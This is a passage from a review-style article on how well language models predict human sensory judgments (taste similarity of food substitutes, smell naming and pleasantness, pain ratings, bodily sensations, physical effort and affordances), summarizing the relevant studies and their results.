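This is only 0.14 for two tasters but 0.89 for 100. A company that replaced its panel with this model would therefore lose most of the benefit of asking many people. A small company that now relies on a few employees would lose much less, and might find the model useful for discarding the weakest candidates before a real tasting.

The model also performed unevenly across categories, scoring 83% on milks and 80% on burgers but only 33% on nuggets. These single-category estimates are imprecise. Milk had the most products and supplied 153 of the 935 pairs. Weighting every category equally lowers the combined model's accuracy from 68.3% to 64.1%.

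Gemini might have recognized some products and recalled their reputations. In its written reasoning, it identified a specific product in 12.5% of pairs, but it was not significantly more accurate on those pairs. Telling it to ignore brands lowered its accuracy by only half a percentage point. The researchers note that these checks do not entirely rule out the influence of reputation.

The researchers chose similarity to the animal product as the target because it is an important influence on how much people like these products. But the benchmark does not show how well newer models would predict liking itself.

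### Why predicting the taste of molecules did not help

The researchers tested whether a model ranks foods better when it has information about how their molecules taste. They used three chemistry models that classify molecules as sweet, bitter, sour, umami or undefined. They took each model's internal representation of the molecules in a food and used it as the chemical information in the Bradley-Terry model.

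| Chemistry model | Accuracy on 2,254 molecules | Accuracy of the combined model on foods |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 90.4% | 67.3% |
| Flavor Analysis and Recognition Transformer | 89.4% | 68.3% |
| ChemBERTa-2 | 84.2% | 68.4% |

The model weakest at chemistry did as well on foods as the others. Each food score is uncertain by about four percentage points, so the test could have missed a small benefit from being better at chemistry. Still, there are good reasons to expect little improvement.

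A molecule's class does not show how strong its taste is or how much of it the food contains. A faintly sweet compound and a very sweet one are in the same class. The researchers estimated each food's chemistry from a database of the compounds in its ingredients, but used only the three heaviest ingredients. This would often leave out salt, spices and flavorings, which people add in small amounts because they taste strong.

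The test molecules were also a poor match for the foods. About 65% were sweet and only six were umami, so a chemistry model could score well while poorly predicting umami, the savory taste that matters for imitation meat.

Many of the differences between two burgers arise when people eat them, and some, such as chewiness, would be missing from even a perfect list of how each molecule tastes. *Beyond basic taste* warns against applying results for compounds in water directly to food, because fat, starch and other components can strengthen or suppress a sensation. *Dynamic Instrumental and Sensory Methods Used to Link Aroma Release* concludes that the amount of aroma a food releases rarely has a simple relationship to how strongly people smell it, except in plain solutions and gels.

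### Words for smells

Smell contributes much of flavor, but English speakers rarely write about it. *AromaGen* (2026) found 92,120 sentences related to smell or taste in 2.97 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text, about one per 32,000 tokens. The search used words such as *odor* and *scent*, so it probably missed some descriptions, but the share is small in any case.

English also has few words for smells themselves. Speakers can call a lemon yellow, but they usually describe its smell as being like lemon. Most people can name only about half of the everyday things they smell without seeing, such as peanut butter or cinnamon, according to *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*. They do much better when choosing from a list, as *Is That “Mr.” or “Ms.” Lemon?* points out, so part of the difficulty is in finding the word.

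Other languages have richer vocabularies for smell. Jahai, the language of a hunter-gatherer community on the Malay Peninsula, has about a dozen words for qualities of smell. One of them, *ltpɨt*, applies to various flowers, perfumes and bearcats, according to *Odor–color associations differ with verbal descriptors for odors*. *Does aroma influence Indigenous and local people’s selection and utilization of plants?* reports that Quechua, in Peru, has 23 terms related to smell.

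Majid, Burenhult and colleagues (2018), in *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures*, asked 30 Jahai speakers and 30 Dutch speakers to name 37 odors, each made from a single compound. The Jahai speakers gave 22 different answers, and 99.5% of their responses were abstract smell words. The Dutch speakers gave 707 different answers, most of which named a source such as flowers or manure. The Jahai speakers also agreed with each other more and answered in about two seconds, while the Dutch speakers took more than 13.

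How hard smells are to name seems to depend on people's way of life as well as on the human nose. *Inter- and Intra-Species Communication of Emotion* reports that the Semaq Beri, who are mobile hunter-gatherers, name odors more easily than a more settled community in the same region. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* suggests that people who seldom need to talk about smells may have little opportunity to learn words for them.

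Naming a smell's source can still convey a lot. If a text says that a chemical smells like bananas, a model can connect that chemical with what people have written about the smell of bananas. Naming a source is less useful for describing a smell with no familiar source, or the difference between the smells of two bananas. Jahai words could help with the first problem, but models are probably trained on very little Jahai text.

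*The intentionality of smell* argues that even someone who has named and classified a smell cannot say what experiencing it is like. As with the inverted spectrum, this limit need not affect predictions of people's judgments.

### Naming and describing odors

Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, tested what models know about smell with 1,010 questions based on existing data. They tried 21 configurations of models from several companies. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with the most reasoning, averaged 64.4% across eight tasks. This table gives the highest score that any configuration achieved on each task:

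| Task | Questions | Highest score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this molecule have a smell? | 175 | 92.0% | 50% |
| Which of four words best describes it? | 175 | 80.0% | 25% |
| Which of two molecules smells stronger? | 175 | 74.9% | 50% |
| Which of two molecules smells more pleasant? | 175 | 74.9% | 50% |
| Which of 138 words describe this molecule? | 100 | 42.2% | – |
| How similar are these two mixtures, on a four-step scale? | 100 | 35.0% | 25% |
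| Which smell receptors does this molecule activate? | 80 | 52.8% | – |
| Which of four sources has these compounds? | 30 | 80.0% | 25% |

The scores without a guessing rate are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an incomplete list and penalize wrong additions.

The models could often pick the right word from four options but struggled to find every suitable word among 138. They did best with words such as *sulfurous*, *floral* and *fruity*, which are associated with recognizable chemical groups, and almost never got *spicy*, *fresh* or *tropical* right.

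The researchers asked every question in two forms, one with the compound's name and one with a SMILES string, a line of characters that encodes the molecule's structure. Models did better with names in all 21 configurations, by about seven percentage points on average and by 18.9 for Llama 3.3. The researchers conclude that models rely mainly on associations with names and less on reasoning about structure. The gap was small for some of the strongest models, but those models may have recognized the molecule from its string and recalled what people say about it.

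They also translated the 138-word task into other languages, for a total of 21. English gave the best average results. When they pooled one model's answers across languages, the best group of related languages scored 0.778 and all 21 scored 0.828, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this gain may come from averaging more answers. The test also could not show the benefit of a vocabulary like Jahai's, because they translated the same English words into every language.

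### Similarity between odors

Knowing that one compound smells of bananas and another of pears is different from knowing how similar the two smell. The models in the benchmark were especially poor at comparing mixtures. They tended to rate similarity by the number of shared molecules. Their accuracy on similar-smelling mixtures was about 85% when the mixtures shared many molecules, but close to zero when they shared few.

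In *Odor Map by LLM Inference of Verbal Descriptions*, Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026) tried to derive similarities between smells from written descriptions. They had GPT-4o-mini describe the smells of 160 substances from Andrew Dravnieks's 1985 collection. More than 100 people had rated how well each of 146 words fitted each smell in that collection. A second model converted each description into a list of coordinates. They then calculated the distance between every pair of substances, once from the descriptions and once from the human ratings, and correlated the two sets of 12,720 distances.

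The correlation was 0.295 with a simple prompt and 0.345 with optimized prompts. Asking the model directly how similar two odors are gave 0.332. Many of the descriptions were sensible, such as bananas for isoamyl acetate and cheese and sweaty socks for isovaleric acid. But the simple prompt also produced remarks about nostalgia and uses in perfume, which affect the distance between two descriptions but convey little about the smell. GPT-4o-mini is also a small and fairly old model, so a stronger one might produce a better map.

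Pashakhanloo and Murthy (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors*, studied about 1,200 foods and drinks with known lists of aroma molecules. They asked a small Llama model for ten adjectives describing the smell of each, and used the model's internal representations of these answers to measure similarity. Then they trained a second model to predict those similarities from the molecules alone. It gives each molecule *a* a list of coordinates $e_a$ and represents a food *m* with $n_m$ molecules by their average:

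$$z_m=\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{a\in m}e_a$$

Two foods count as similar if their averages point in similar directions. This allows different molecules to play the same role, so two foods can be similar without sharing any. On foods left out of training, the predicted similarities had a correlation of 0.545 with the similarities based on the adjectives, compared with 0.292 for a measure of how many molecules two foods share. For pairs that shared no molecules, the predictions still had a correlation of 0.432.

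These numbers show that molecules can predict how a language model describes a food's smell. They do not show how well the descriptions match what people smell, because nobody collected human ratings of the foods. However, the learned coordinates of single molecules agreed with separate human descriptions better than chance, with a correlation of 0.57 for the 20 molecules whose coordinates were most stable. Training on adjectives for smell or taste gave better agreement than training on adjectives for appearance or texture, which suggests that the smell descriptions contain some real information about odor. The data did not include concentrations, so a trace of a compound counted as much as a large amount.

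An older approach combined text with human ratings. *Predicting natural language descriptions of mono-molecular odorants* (Gutiérrez, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2018) started with people's ratings of molecules on a small set of general words, then used relationships between smell words, learned from text, to extend those ratings to up to 70 descriptors. The method relied on the human ratings to link the words to the molecules.

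### How pleasant an odor is

In the benchmark by Makri and colleagues, the models predicted pleasantness better than similarity. The best correlations with people's ratings were about 0.60 for the pleasantness of single molecules and about 0.35 for the similarity of mixtures. The overall strength of a model made little difference to how well it chose the more pleasant of two molecules. Llama 3.3 had the lowest overall score but got 72.0% of these pairs right, close to the highest score on this task, 74.9%.

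This is roughly the opposite of color, where models reproduce similarities well but similarities reveal little about liking. The comparison is not entirely fair, since judging mixtures is harder than judging single molecules. But there are reasons to expect text to convey pleasantness well. People can call a smell disgusting even when they cannot name it. *AromaGen* also analyzed how people use smell words in web text and found that the main difference was between words for pleasant and unpleasant smells.

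People from different cultures also agree fairly well about which smells are pleasant. In Majid's experiment, Jahai and Dutch speakers made similar faces when they first smelled the odors, even though they described them so differently. *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals* found that judgments of pleasantness varied less between 16 world regions than judgments of intensity did. In *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, fish was the least pleasant odor in all four cultures, but people's ratings varied more for the unpleasant smells than for the pleasant ones.

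Pleasantness can also depend on concentration. GPT-4o-mini described indole, a compound used in perfumes, as fecal at high concentrations and similar to jasmine at low ones. Asking a model how pleasant indole smells without giving its concentration leaves out the most important information.

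## Pain and other sensations inside the body

No instrument measures how much a sore back hurts, so researchers have to ask the person who has it. They use "predicting pain" to mean three different tasks, and a model can do well at one and badly at another.

### Typical, expressed and felt pain

The simplest task is rating how much an event, such as dental drilling without an anesthetic, usually hurts. The right answer is an average over many people, and a model can use anything written about dentists.

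A model can also judge how much pain a person expresses in writing. The standard is how careful readers judge the same text, using its words and whatever they know about pain in general.

Predicting how much pain the writer feels is harder than either. In practice, this means predicting her rating on a scale that usually runs from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). Two patients might both write that they have a stabbing pain in the hip, but one might rate it 5 and the other 8. The second may be in more pain, or she may just use higher numbers. The worst pain people can imagine probably depends on what they have experienced, so someone who has had kidney stones may save 9 and 10 for those.

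People who disagree about whether a wall is blue or green can at least measure the light it reflects, but measuring the cause of a pain doesn't show how much it hurts. MDedge describes an experiment in which ten volunteers learned to predict the strength of a painful stimulus from the delay between a tone and the stimulus. The researchers then gave them the strongest stimulus after a delay that led them to expect a weaker one. All ten reported less pain, and their pain-related brain activity declined too. The stimulus seems to have actually hurt less, which a reader could not have learned from even a perfect description of the stimulus.

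People may also change their pain ratings to suit the listener. *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department* (Hsu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which patients with foot and ankle problems reported more pain to the surgeon than to the nurse, perhaps because they hoped for quicker treatment.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that the score $s_i$ that person *i* gives is the sum of the pain she feels, $p_i$, and a personal tendency to use high or low numbers, $h_i$:

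$$s_i = p_i + h_i$$

If the tendency is unrelated to the pain, it limits correlations just as random error does in the formula for the noise ceiling. Even exact estimates of everyone's pain would have a correlation with their scores of only 0.89 if the variance of *h* is a quarter of the variance of *p*, and 0.71 if the two are equal. Nobody knows which is closer, because nobody can observe *p* and *h* separately. Asking each patient twice would do little to separate them, since she would probably use the scale the same way both times. A noise ceiling calculated from repeated ratings would include her tendency in the signal, so it would be too high for a model that could infer her pain but not her tendency.

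### How much events usually hurt

Few researchers, if any, have directly compared models' ratings of painful events with people's. Healthcare IT News' *AI may help improve equity in pain treatment, MGB study shows* describes one of the closest attempts, in which models rated the pain in a set of patient cases before recommending treatment. GPT-4 most often rated the pain as severe and Google's Gemini as moderate. The models evidently used the scale differently, but they might still have ranked the cases in much the same order.

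Results for related judgments are mixed. Ogg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings of emotional words were close to people's, which is encouraging because pain is unpleasant and text conveys unpleasantness well. But Lee and colleagues found that models rated disease words such as *leukemia* and *rabies* lower for interoception than people did, yet rated words like *poem* and *majesty* highly. The models may associate feelings inside the body more with emotion than with illness.

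*The psycholinguistic and affective structure of words conveying pain* (Borelli, Crepaldi and colleagues, 2018) reports how 1,020 Italians rated 512 words that convey physical or social pain. Researchers could directly test whether a model's ratings match theirs by giving it the same words and instructions, although the model might have seen the published ratings in training.

*The Pain Axis* (2026) examines how models represent pain internally, not whether their ratings match people's, but some of its sentences would also be useful for a rating test. It includes control sentences that share one property with pain. Some of these describe frightening situations without harm, and others describe harmless sensations such as the weight of a blanket. The paper also includes 100 sentences, each in a first-person and a third-person version, about painful situations in which the person feels nothing.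 A model that rated pain from injury-related words would, unlike a careful human reader, give these sentences a high score.

### People who have never felt pain

Some of the best evidence about what words can convey comes from people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare hereditary condition. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested whether such people can judge how much pain others feel. The blogger Neurocritic (2006) describes the method in *Misery and Empathy*. The 12 patients had shown no discomfort at pinpricks, strong pressure or contact with a 50°C object. They and a large control group rated the pain of described situations from 1 to 10, once for themselves and once for other people. The situations ranged from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller.

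The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ detectably from the control group's. The patients were also about as likely as the controls to see pain in facial expressions. But their ratings were significantly lower and more variable than the controls' when they watched video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar or someone missing a jump from a diving board. Viewers could not see the victims' faces or hear them cry out.

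This is good evidence that people can learn how much things hurt without feeling pain themselves. The patients had learned from others that drilling a tooth is much worse than a mosquito bite, and a language model could plausibly learn the same from text. But the patients, like the blind participants in the color studies, were not restricted to words, since they had spent their lives watching other people wince. With only 12 patients, the researchers could also have missed a modest difference in the ratings of described situations.

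The video results suggest a possible limit to such learning. Most people have heard what dental drilling is like, but not how much a particular fall from a particular bar hurts. Viewers have to judge that from the height of the fall and the way the body lands, and the control group could also draw on memories of their own falls. If this explains the difference, a language model should do better on familiar injuries than on accidents described only by their physical details. Researchers could test this by describing the height, surface and first point of impact of many falls, then comparing models' ratings with people's.

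Among the patients, but not the controls, those with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings. A 2009 brain-imaging study by Danziger's team may help explain this. According to the British Psychological Society, when the patients watched painful clips, the more empathic ones had more activity in brain regions involved in taking another person's perspective. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* adds that the patients had normal responses in the two regions that usually respond both to one's own pain and to other people's. The patients may therefore have reached judgments similar to everyone else's partly by thinking about the victim's situation instead of recalling a similar pain. That possibility is encouraging for models, which have no pain of their own to recall.

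### Judging pain from a patient's own account

Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain Experience*, tested GPT-4 on 43 narratives written in Spanish by people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic widespread pain. The writers described their pain, its history, its treatment and its effects on their lives. A psychologist and a physiotherapist had already scored each narrative from 0 to 10 for severity (pain and overall suffering) and disability (how far the condition disrupted the writer's life). GPT-4 scored each narrative ten times on the same scales.

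GPT-4 agreed with the two experts fairly well, but less well than they agreed with each other. For severity, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.45 and 0.51 for GPT-4 and either expert, and 0.66 for the two experts. For disability, it was between 0.47 and 0.57 for GPT-4 and either expert, and 0.69 for the two experts. Weighted percent agreement, which gives partial credit for nearby scores, was about 0.94 or 0.95 for GPT-4 and the experts, and 0.95 or 0.96 for the two experts. These figures are high partly because most scores were between 6 and 10, so two readers could easily come close by chance.

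The model also scored severity too high, averaging about 8.1 where the experts averaged 7.4 and 7.3. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 1.2 points compared with the experts' average. Giving every narrative the experts' overall average score would have produced a typical error of 1.45. Subtracting the model's average excess of 0.7 points from each of its scores would reduce its error to about 0.95. Much of the error therefore came from scoring too high overall, which is easy to correct with a few human scores for comparison.

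The patients had also completed questionnaires about themselves. One measured the impact of fibromyalgia over the previous week, and another measured depression. The correlations below are for GPT-4 at its default temperature, with its ten scores averaged:

| Reader | Score given to the narrative | Correlation with impact | Correlation with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Severity | 0.41 | 0.44 |
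| GPT-4 | Severity | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Experts | Disability | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | Disability | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The experts did no better than GPT-4 with the same narratives, so GPT-4's correlations of 0.43 and 0.49 do not necessarily mean that it is poor at understanding pain. At the lowest temperature, its correlations fell to 0.36 and 0.42. With only 43 patients, none of these differences means much, because a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.65.

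So the main limit probably lies outside the model, partly in the mismatch between the narratives and the questionnaire. The narratives covered years of illness and relied on memory, while the questionnaire covered one week and asked about physical function and other symptoms as well as pain. Most readers would give a high score to someone who had a terrible decade but a good week, and that person would score low on the questionnaire. The severity scores also correlated about as strongly with depression as with the impact of the illness, so both the experts and the model may have responded partly to general distress.

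Some narratives included the patients' own pain ratings, which made their scores much easier to predict. For example, GPT-4 gave one patient a severity score of 4, and its explanation was that her pain had fallen from 8 or 9 to between 3 and 4.

A computer might beat the experts' score using the same text, because it can detect patterns that people may overlook. Nunes, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Chronic pain patient narratives allow for the estimation of current pain intensity*, trained simple classifiers on interviews with 65 arthritis patients to predict whether each patient rated their current pain as mild, moderate or severe. They report that patients with mild pain relied more on verbs, those with moderate pain on adverbs, and those with severe pain on nouns and adjectives, which are differences few doctors would listen for. However, the researchers tried 12 combinations of classifiers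 and language features on a small sample, so the pattern may not hold for other patients.

### When the topic determines the text

How much pain people express in writing also depends on the topic they are given. In *Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses*, Lee, You and Dildine (2026) studied pain catastrophizing (dwelling on pain, magnifying its threat and feeling helpless to control it) using writing by 91 adults with chronic pain who were taking opioids long-term. Each participant was randomly assigned to write for ten minutes about their worst flare-up, a good day, or whatever came to mind. They then put a hand in water at 4°C for up to two minutes and answered a questionnaire about how much they had catastrophized during the test.

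Claude Opus 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini each scored every text for catastrophizing from 0 to 1. Their scores correlated strongly with those of human readers, who agreed closely with each other. All four gave higher scores to the accounts of flare-ups than to the other texts. But only Gemini's scores correlated significantly with the patients' own answers about the cold-water test, and that correlation was just 0.22. None of the models' scores correlated significantly with how intense the patients said their pain was.

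The researchers expected the weak relationship with pain intensity. People can be in severe pain without catastrophizing. The weak relationship with the patients' own catastrophizing is more disappointing, but the random topics probably account for some of it. A calm person describing her worst flare-up will produce a more distressed text than an anxious person describing a good day. The topics therefore made the texts differ greatly in ways unrelated to the writers, whose own catastrophizing scores did not differ significantly between topics. The questionnaire was also about a hand in cold water, which few patients are likely to have written about.

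The models' scores did correlate with the writers' anxiety before and just after writing, at 0.24 to 0.41. As with the fibromyalgia narratives, distress seems to have been easier to detect from the text than the specific quality the researchers wanted to measure.

A fairer test would use ordinary text and ask patients about the pain it describes at about the time it was written. *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives* describes a plan for a test closer to this, using clinical notes from the US Veterans Affairs health system. The researchers will compare two language models' identification of severe pain, defined as at least 7 out of 10, with patients' survey answers. They had no results when they published the plan. Because clinicians write the notes, the models will have only a clinician's summary of each patient's pain.

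### How well physicians do

Physicians, who can see and hear their patients, also find it hard to predict how patients will rate their own pain. Hsu and colleagues filmed 279 patients at the emergency department of a hospital in Taiwan while nurses assessed how urgently each patient needed care. The patients rated their own pain from 0 to 10. Five emergency physicians divided the videos between them and rated the patients' pain on the same scale, using facial expressions, posture, vital signs and the patients' complaints.

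The physicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with the patients'. They rated 37% of patients at least two points lower than the patients rated themselves, and 19% at least two points higher. For each additional point a patient reported, the physicians' ratings rose by only 0.3 points on average.

This agreement would probably have been even lower if the physicians had not sometimes heard the patient's own number. The researchers left those numbers in the recordings and told the physicians to take them into account. On the other hand, the patients' COVID-19 masks hid part of their faces, which may have lowered agreement. The physicians also disagreed with one another. On five practice videos that they all rated, their agreement was 0.59, where 1 is perfect.

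Of the 52 patients whose pain physicians rated much too high, 49 had reported no pain. They often had problems such as dizziness, fever or nausea, which can make a person look miserable without causing pain. The physicians may have correctly noticed suffering and then recorded it as pain because that was the only scale they had.

The underestimates are harder to interpret. The physicians tended to give lower scores to younger patients and less urgent cases. The researchers suggest that physicians rely too much on their own experience and that some patients overstate their pain. Without an outside measure of pain, nobody can determine how much each contributed.

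The physicians' correlation of 0.46 is close to GPT-4's correlations with the fibromyalgia questionnaire, so a correlation in the 0.40s is weak evidence of a defect specific to language models. The two studies used different patients and measures, so the similarity does not show that the model is as good as a physician.

### Pain in the voice

The emergency physicians could hear how patients spoke as well as what they said, and pain can change the loudness and pitch of a voice. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested whether models that accept both sound and text can use these changes to detect pain. The researchers used recordings of 51 people who had put a hand in ice-cold or warm water. In some recordings the speakers read a sentence unrelated to pain, and in others they said their pain rating aloud. The researchers had seven models classify each speaker as in pain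 or not, counting a rating of 4 or more out of 10 as pain.

The models were 89.1% to 99.7% accurate when the speakers stated their pain rating, but 48.1% to 50.2% accurate when only the voice could reveal the pain. Guessing would give 50%. These figures average the accuracy for people in pain and people not in pain. Giving the models twenty labeled examples from the same speaker hardly helped.

The high scores show very little about whether a model understands pain, because it only has to recognize the spoken number and compare it with 4. The failure on neutral sentences is more informative, because the recordings did contain some evidence of pain. A simple classifier trained on 88 measurements of the sound reached 65.7%, and another, trained on the early audio layers of one of the models, reached 74.1% on speakers who were not in its training data. Information about pain became weaker in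 the model's later layers, which turn sound into something closer to words.

Loss of information cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the stronger models could detect the relevant differences. When the researchers exaggerated the pitch or loudness of two clips, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always identified the higher or louder one, but it still performed at chance on pain.

The researchers then wrote the measurements of each voice into the prompt and explained what they meant. They asked which of two clips, by the same speaker reading the same sentence, was more likely to come from someone in pain. When Gemini also had the sound and a transcript, adding the measurements raised its accuracy from 49.5% to 81.7%. With only the written measurements, its accuracy was 89.4%.

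So a model that cannot hear pain in a voice can infer it from a written description of that voice. This is consistent with the idea that text lacks some information about the body mainly because people seldom write it down. Few people would note that their voice became quieter and higher while their hand was in ice water. The comparison was also unusually easy in one respect, because using two clips by the same speaker removes differences in how people normally talk and much of the difference in how they use the pain scale. The written measurements gave no similar benefit for single recordings.

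### Bodily sensations and beauty

People also notice sensations inside the body when they judge things that do not hurt. In a study by Washizu and colleagues, more than 500 people rated the beauty of 347 photographs and reported their emotions and where in their bodies they felt something. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) later put comparable questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models received the photographs themselves, so this did not test learning from text alone.

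The models' average beauty ratings followed nearly the same pattern as people's but were higher by a nearly constant 1.3 to 1.4 points on a nine-point scale. The emotions that accompanied beauty were also mostly the same. Admiration, joy and satisfaction were stronger for beautiful pictures, and disgust and anxiety were weaker. Awe was among the exceptions, since it rose with beauty in every model but had no significant relationship with it in people.

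The models' reports of bodily sensations matched people's much less well. People reported more sensation in the upper abdomen when they found a picture beautiful, but beauty had no significant relationship with sensation in the other six parts of the body. Most of the models did not show this increase, and instead reported less sensation in the hands and feet for beautiful pictures. For arousal, people reported more sensation only in the lower abdomen, while the models often reported more across the whole body.

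A model can therefore reproduce the average verdict on a picture without reproducing the sensations that people report along with it. This is enough for anyone who needs only the verdict, at least for photographs like these. Failing to reproduce the sensations would matter more for a judgment that depends largely on them, such as whether a chair is comfortable.

The cause of the mismatch is uncertain. People rarely write that a landscape gave them a feeling in the upper abdomen, so models may have had little chance to learn the connection. The researchers also suggest that the later training of chatbots may have changed how models answer questions about bodies. Comparing versions of a model with and without that training, as Cheung's team did for moral biases, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

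## Physical effort and bodily danger

How tiring or dangerous a task is depends on the strength, size, fatigue and injuries of the person doing it. General descriptions of a task rarely mention these.

Suppose an apartment listing says "fourth floor, no elevator", and Ana and her father each consider carrying a 20-kilogram box up the stairs. Ana can lift at most 50 kilograms. Her father can lift at most 25, and he has a weak knee. A simple way to define effort is as the share of a person's strength that a task uses:

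$$\text{effort}=\frac{\text{force needed}}{\text{strength}}$$

Lifting the box takes 40% of Ana's strength and 80% of her father's. The stairs are also more dangerous for him, because his knee could give way. The listing doesn't indicate any of this.

A model given only the listing will probably misjudge the climb for at least one of them, as would a friend who had read only the listing, because both lack information about the person. If the prompt also mentioned the knee and the model still misjudged the climb, that would suggest it had not learned how a weak knee affects climbing stairs. Only this second error would be evidence of a limit on what models can learn from text.

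### How hard work feels

Exercise researchers usually use the Borg scale, which runs from 6 to 20, to measure how hard an activity feels. In the version printed in *Sensorless model-based tension control for a cable-driven exosuit* (2024), 6 means no exertion at all, 9 very light, 13 somewhat hard, 17 very hard and 20 maximal exertion. In *The effects of motivational verbal phrases on isoinertial force production*, participants chose a number right after 30 seconds of squats, before they got any feedback on their performance.

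If Ana rates the climb 9 and her father rates it 17, a model that answers 13 for everyone matches their average but is off by four points for each of them.

A related scale runs from 0 to 10. According to *Exploring actual and perceived levels of physical activity intensity during virtual reality*, researchers told participants to report what they actually felt, not what they thought they should. A text-only model has no exertion to report, so at best it can predict what people would say.

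Very few published studies, possibly none, seem to have directly tested whether language models can predict these ratings. The movement ratings that Xu's team studied are the nearest substitute, but they do not measure how tiring anything is. The claim that models cannot judge exertion is therefore mostly an inference.

Researchers already have human data that would allow a better test. *Rating of Perceived Exertion* reports estimated Borg ratings for 6,311 people on exercise bikes or treadmills at set blood lactate levels, a sign of how intensely the muscles are working. *Psychological and physiological moderators of perceived exertion in aerobics* describes a smaller study that recorded people's ratings during step aerobics, along with their heart rates, which they couldn't see. Both studies were designed to find out which personal characteristics affect the ratings.

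With data like these, researchers could first give a model only the treadmill's speed and slope, then add the person's age, weight and fitness, and finally the heart rate. If the predictions improved greatly at each step, missing information would explain much of the original error. If they stayed poor with all these details, the model might not have learned how the details relate to exertion, or people might be using the scale differently.

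### When a reward is worth the work

People often turn down a reward if it takes too much work. Psychologists call this effort discounting, because the reward loses value as the effort increases. One common formula is

$$V=R-kE^2$$

where *R* is the reward, *E* is the effort and *k* is how much the person dislikes effort. Squaring *E* makes each additional bit of effort cost more than the last.

Suppose someone offers Ana and her father a choice between $10 for lifting the box and $5 for doing nothing, and *k* is 10 for both. Lifting the box for $10 is worth 10 − 10 × 0.4² = $8.40 to Ana, so she lifts it. It is worth only 10 − 10 × 0.8² = $3.60 to her father, so he takes the $5. They read the same offer, value money equally and dislike effort equally, but they choose differently because Ana is stronger.

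A preference model could partly make up for not knowing their strength. If *F* is the force needed and *S* is the person's strength, the formula becomes

$$V=R-\frac{k}{S^2}F^2$$

The model therefore needs only one number for each person, *k*/*S*², which it could estimate from a few earlier choices without learning *k* or *S* separately. But that number would become wrong if the father hurt his back.

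Effort does not seem to affect models' own work in this way. In *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), 23 models did eight tasks that economists use because people find them laborious, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Promising the models money for correct answers had no detectable effect on their performance, and neither did telling them to behave like human participants.

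This experiment is only weak evidence about physical effort. The tasks were mental, and the models were already at least 90% accurate on half of them, which left little room for improvement. Also, a model that does not respond to promised pay could still predict that people would work harder if they were promised pay.

### What a body can do with an object

Psychologists have done more research on affordances, or what a particular body can do. In 2000, Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson tested whether patterns of word use reveal them. A camper who has forgotten her pillow can use an old sweater filled with leaves, but not one filled with water. People readily distinguished between sentences describing these two options, but the word-pattern models of the time did not.

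In 2022, Cameron Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer language models. Only GPT-3 was sensitive to the difference, and it accounted for about a third of the effect on people's judgments. Later models did better on a similar task. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote new problems in which people and models had to choose an unusual replacement for a tool, such as a table tennis racket for digging a hole. GPT-4o did about as well as people when prompted to reason step by step, but GPT-3.5 did worse.

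These problems depend mostly on the object, since almost anyone could move soil with a racket. In *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied the role of the body by asking 528 people in China which of 14 actions they could perform with each of 24 objects. They calculated the share of people who considered each action possible, such as 88% for grasping a hammer, and then correlated these shares between objects of neighboring sizes.

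Objects of neighboring sizes usually allowed similar actions, but the correlation in allowed actions fell to around zero between objects averaging 77 centimeters across and those averaging 146. People mostly grasp, hold or throw the smaller objects and sit or stand on the larger ones. The researchers place this boundary at human body size, which is only roughly right, since most adults are taller than 146 centimeters.

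Feng and colleagues gave language models the same task with object names instead of pictures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed a drop in the same place, though a smaller one than people did, while two older models, BERT and GPT-2, did not. In the main test of the drop's size, GPT-4's was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046) and GPT-3.5's fell just short of significance (p = 0.061). GPT-3.5 is the better test of learning from text because OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on images. The evidence is therefore suggestive but not strong.

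A reviewer of *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* noted, in comments published with the online version, that written descriptions of actions mostly concern typical human behavior, and that the models may reflect this. That would explain how text can convey the boundary. It would also mean the models had learned what a typical adult can do, which may not help much in judging what a small child or someone in a wheelchair can do.

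People can adjust for a different body. When Feng and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the size of a cat, the boundary moved toward smaller objects. It moved toward larger ones when participants imagined being the size of an elephant, but that shift was not statistically significant. The researchers did not try this with the models, but they could easily do so by describing a particular body in the prompt and checking whether the model's answers change as people's do.

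People also make such adjustments for their real bodies. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people use their leg length to judge whether they can climb a step, and their shoulder width to judge whether they can fit through a gap. According to *Owning an Overweight or Underweight Body*, when people's bodies become wider, they quickly change their judgments of which openings they can pass through. A written description of a doorway could include its width, but readers would still need to know their own width to judge whether they could fit.

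### Credit for trying

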